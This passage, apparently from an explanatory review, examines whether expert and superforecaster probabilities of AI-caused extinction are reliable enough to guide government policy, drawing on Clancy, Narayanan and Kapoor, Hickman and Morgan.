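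Clancy also sees a bias called "correlated pessimism". Clancy thinks pessimists are more likely to become experts on catastrophe than optimists are to become superforecasters. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that a natural disaster such as an asteroid would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100, compared with 0.01% for the least worried third. However, these figures don't compare experts with superforecasters, and those two groups gave almost identical estimates of extinction from natural causes.

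Clancy recommends pursuing faster science and lower biological risk as separate goals, rather than settling the question with a pooled estimate. This is much like a government cutting taxes to encourage growth while subsidising clean energy.

### Whether governments should use the probabilities at all

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore these estimates, however carefully they are combined. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction from AI has happened. The second is to use a reliable theory, as astronomers do when they extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to rare large ones, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is to rely on personal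 judgement backed by a good record, but nobody has a record of predicting human extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor point to the spread of estimates in the 2022 tournament. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of superforecasters put it at 1% or less. They think the numbers mostly reflect how much different groups "fret about AI".

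They also argue that scoring can't identify forecasters who overestimate rare dangers. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always gives an event's true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. True probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each forecaster answers a different set of questions. It would take on the order of a hundred million questions to be confident that the better forecaster would score higher under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

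Those numbers are so large mainly because of the experiment's design. If both forecasters answered the same questions, differences in difficulty would cancel, and about 100,000 would be enough under the first rule. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. An even simpler test could distinguish a person who says 1% from one who says one in a million, because among 1,000 such events the first expects about ten to happen and the second expects none. The main obstacle to these tests is the lack of 1,000 events comparable to extinction from AI.

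Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. If it stops companies from releasing AI models openly, it owes them an explanation, and an expert estimate of a 5% risk doesn't count as one. This argument about legitimacy doesn't depend on scoring forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, so they say little about why forecasters might underestimate the risk.

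A government can't avoid acting as if it had a probability of catastrophe in mind. Suppose a policy costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of damage. The policy is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.02%. A government that accepts those figures but rejects the policy as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower, and writing down its estimate would at least allow others to challenge it.

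Hickman (2024), who worked on the forecasting site Metaculus, also argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities can inform policy even for rare or unique events. They make it possible to check who has predicted AI progress well, and they can be used alongside scenarios and other qualitative predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI progress can be useful, but they disagree with Hickman about forecasts of extinction, which cannot be checked until it is too late.

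The reply also doesn't solve the problem of legitimacy. A government may need a better justification for forbidding someone to publish software than for deciding how to spend $10 billion. But declining to act can also impose a risk on people who haven't agreed to it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. They can consistently claim this without knowing how large the risk is, but they still need to justify it to sceptics.

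In a comment on their essay, a reader points out that policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk, which a single estimate doesn't tell them, however accurate it is. For example, an expert might say 5% because she expects strict safety laws, but 15% without them. If a government reads the 5%, decides that the danger is small and drops the laws, the risk by her estimate rises to 15%.

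Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose choosing policies that suit a wide range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They developed this approach in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay that compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. Later that year, Kapoor and several co-authors who disagreed about AI's future listed policies they could all support. According to a summary of *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, these included independent audits and keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own.

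Their current position puts more emphasis on how powerful AI may become. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. They want society to become more resilient, and they treat alignment as only one of many defences. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. They summarise their view in four theses, none of which includes a probability of catastrophe.

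Even when a policy makes sense at every estimate, governments still need probabilities to decide how much to do. A $50 million programme to protect power grids from AI-assisted attacks may be worthwhile whether the risk of catastrophe is 0.01% or 10%, but at 10% it is probably far too little.

Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, says that experts know enough to make informed predictions on some topics but not on others. In Morgan's view, elicitation should build on the best available research, and governments should use it only when that research leaves them knowing too little to make a timely decision. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan warns against treating it as a cheap substitute for doing the science. AI Impacts' survey took most participants about 15 minutes. A survey of that length is a reasonable way to learn what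 researchers think, but it involves much less careful reasoning than Morgan has in mind.

Morgan also considers words alone inadequate for describing uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, want to "cut the charade of quantification" and say plainly that some experts are worried. They point out that people also interpret numbers very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, about a thousand times higher than Narayanan and Kapoor would consider optimistic. But without a number, one minister could take "a serious risk" to mean 15% and another 0.1%, and neither would notice the misunderstanding.

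Morgan's distinction between topics that experts can and can't predict may also apply to parts of a single question. An engineer who has spent five years testing whether AI systems obey shutdown commands has some basis for predicting how the next system will do on those tests. She has much less basis for predicting whether rival governments would agree to stop building such systems, which an arms control specialist might judge better. Growiec and Prettner know of no study that has asked experts for their four probabilities separately. Such a study could put each question to the people best able to answer it, and would show which parts nobody knows enough to estimate.
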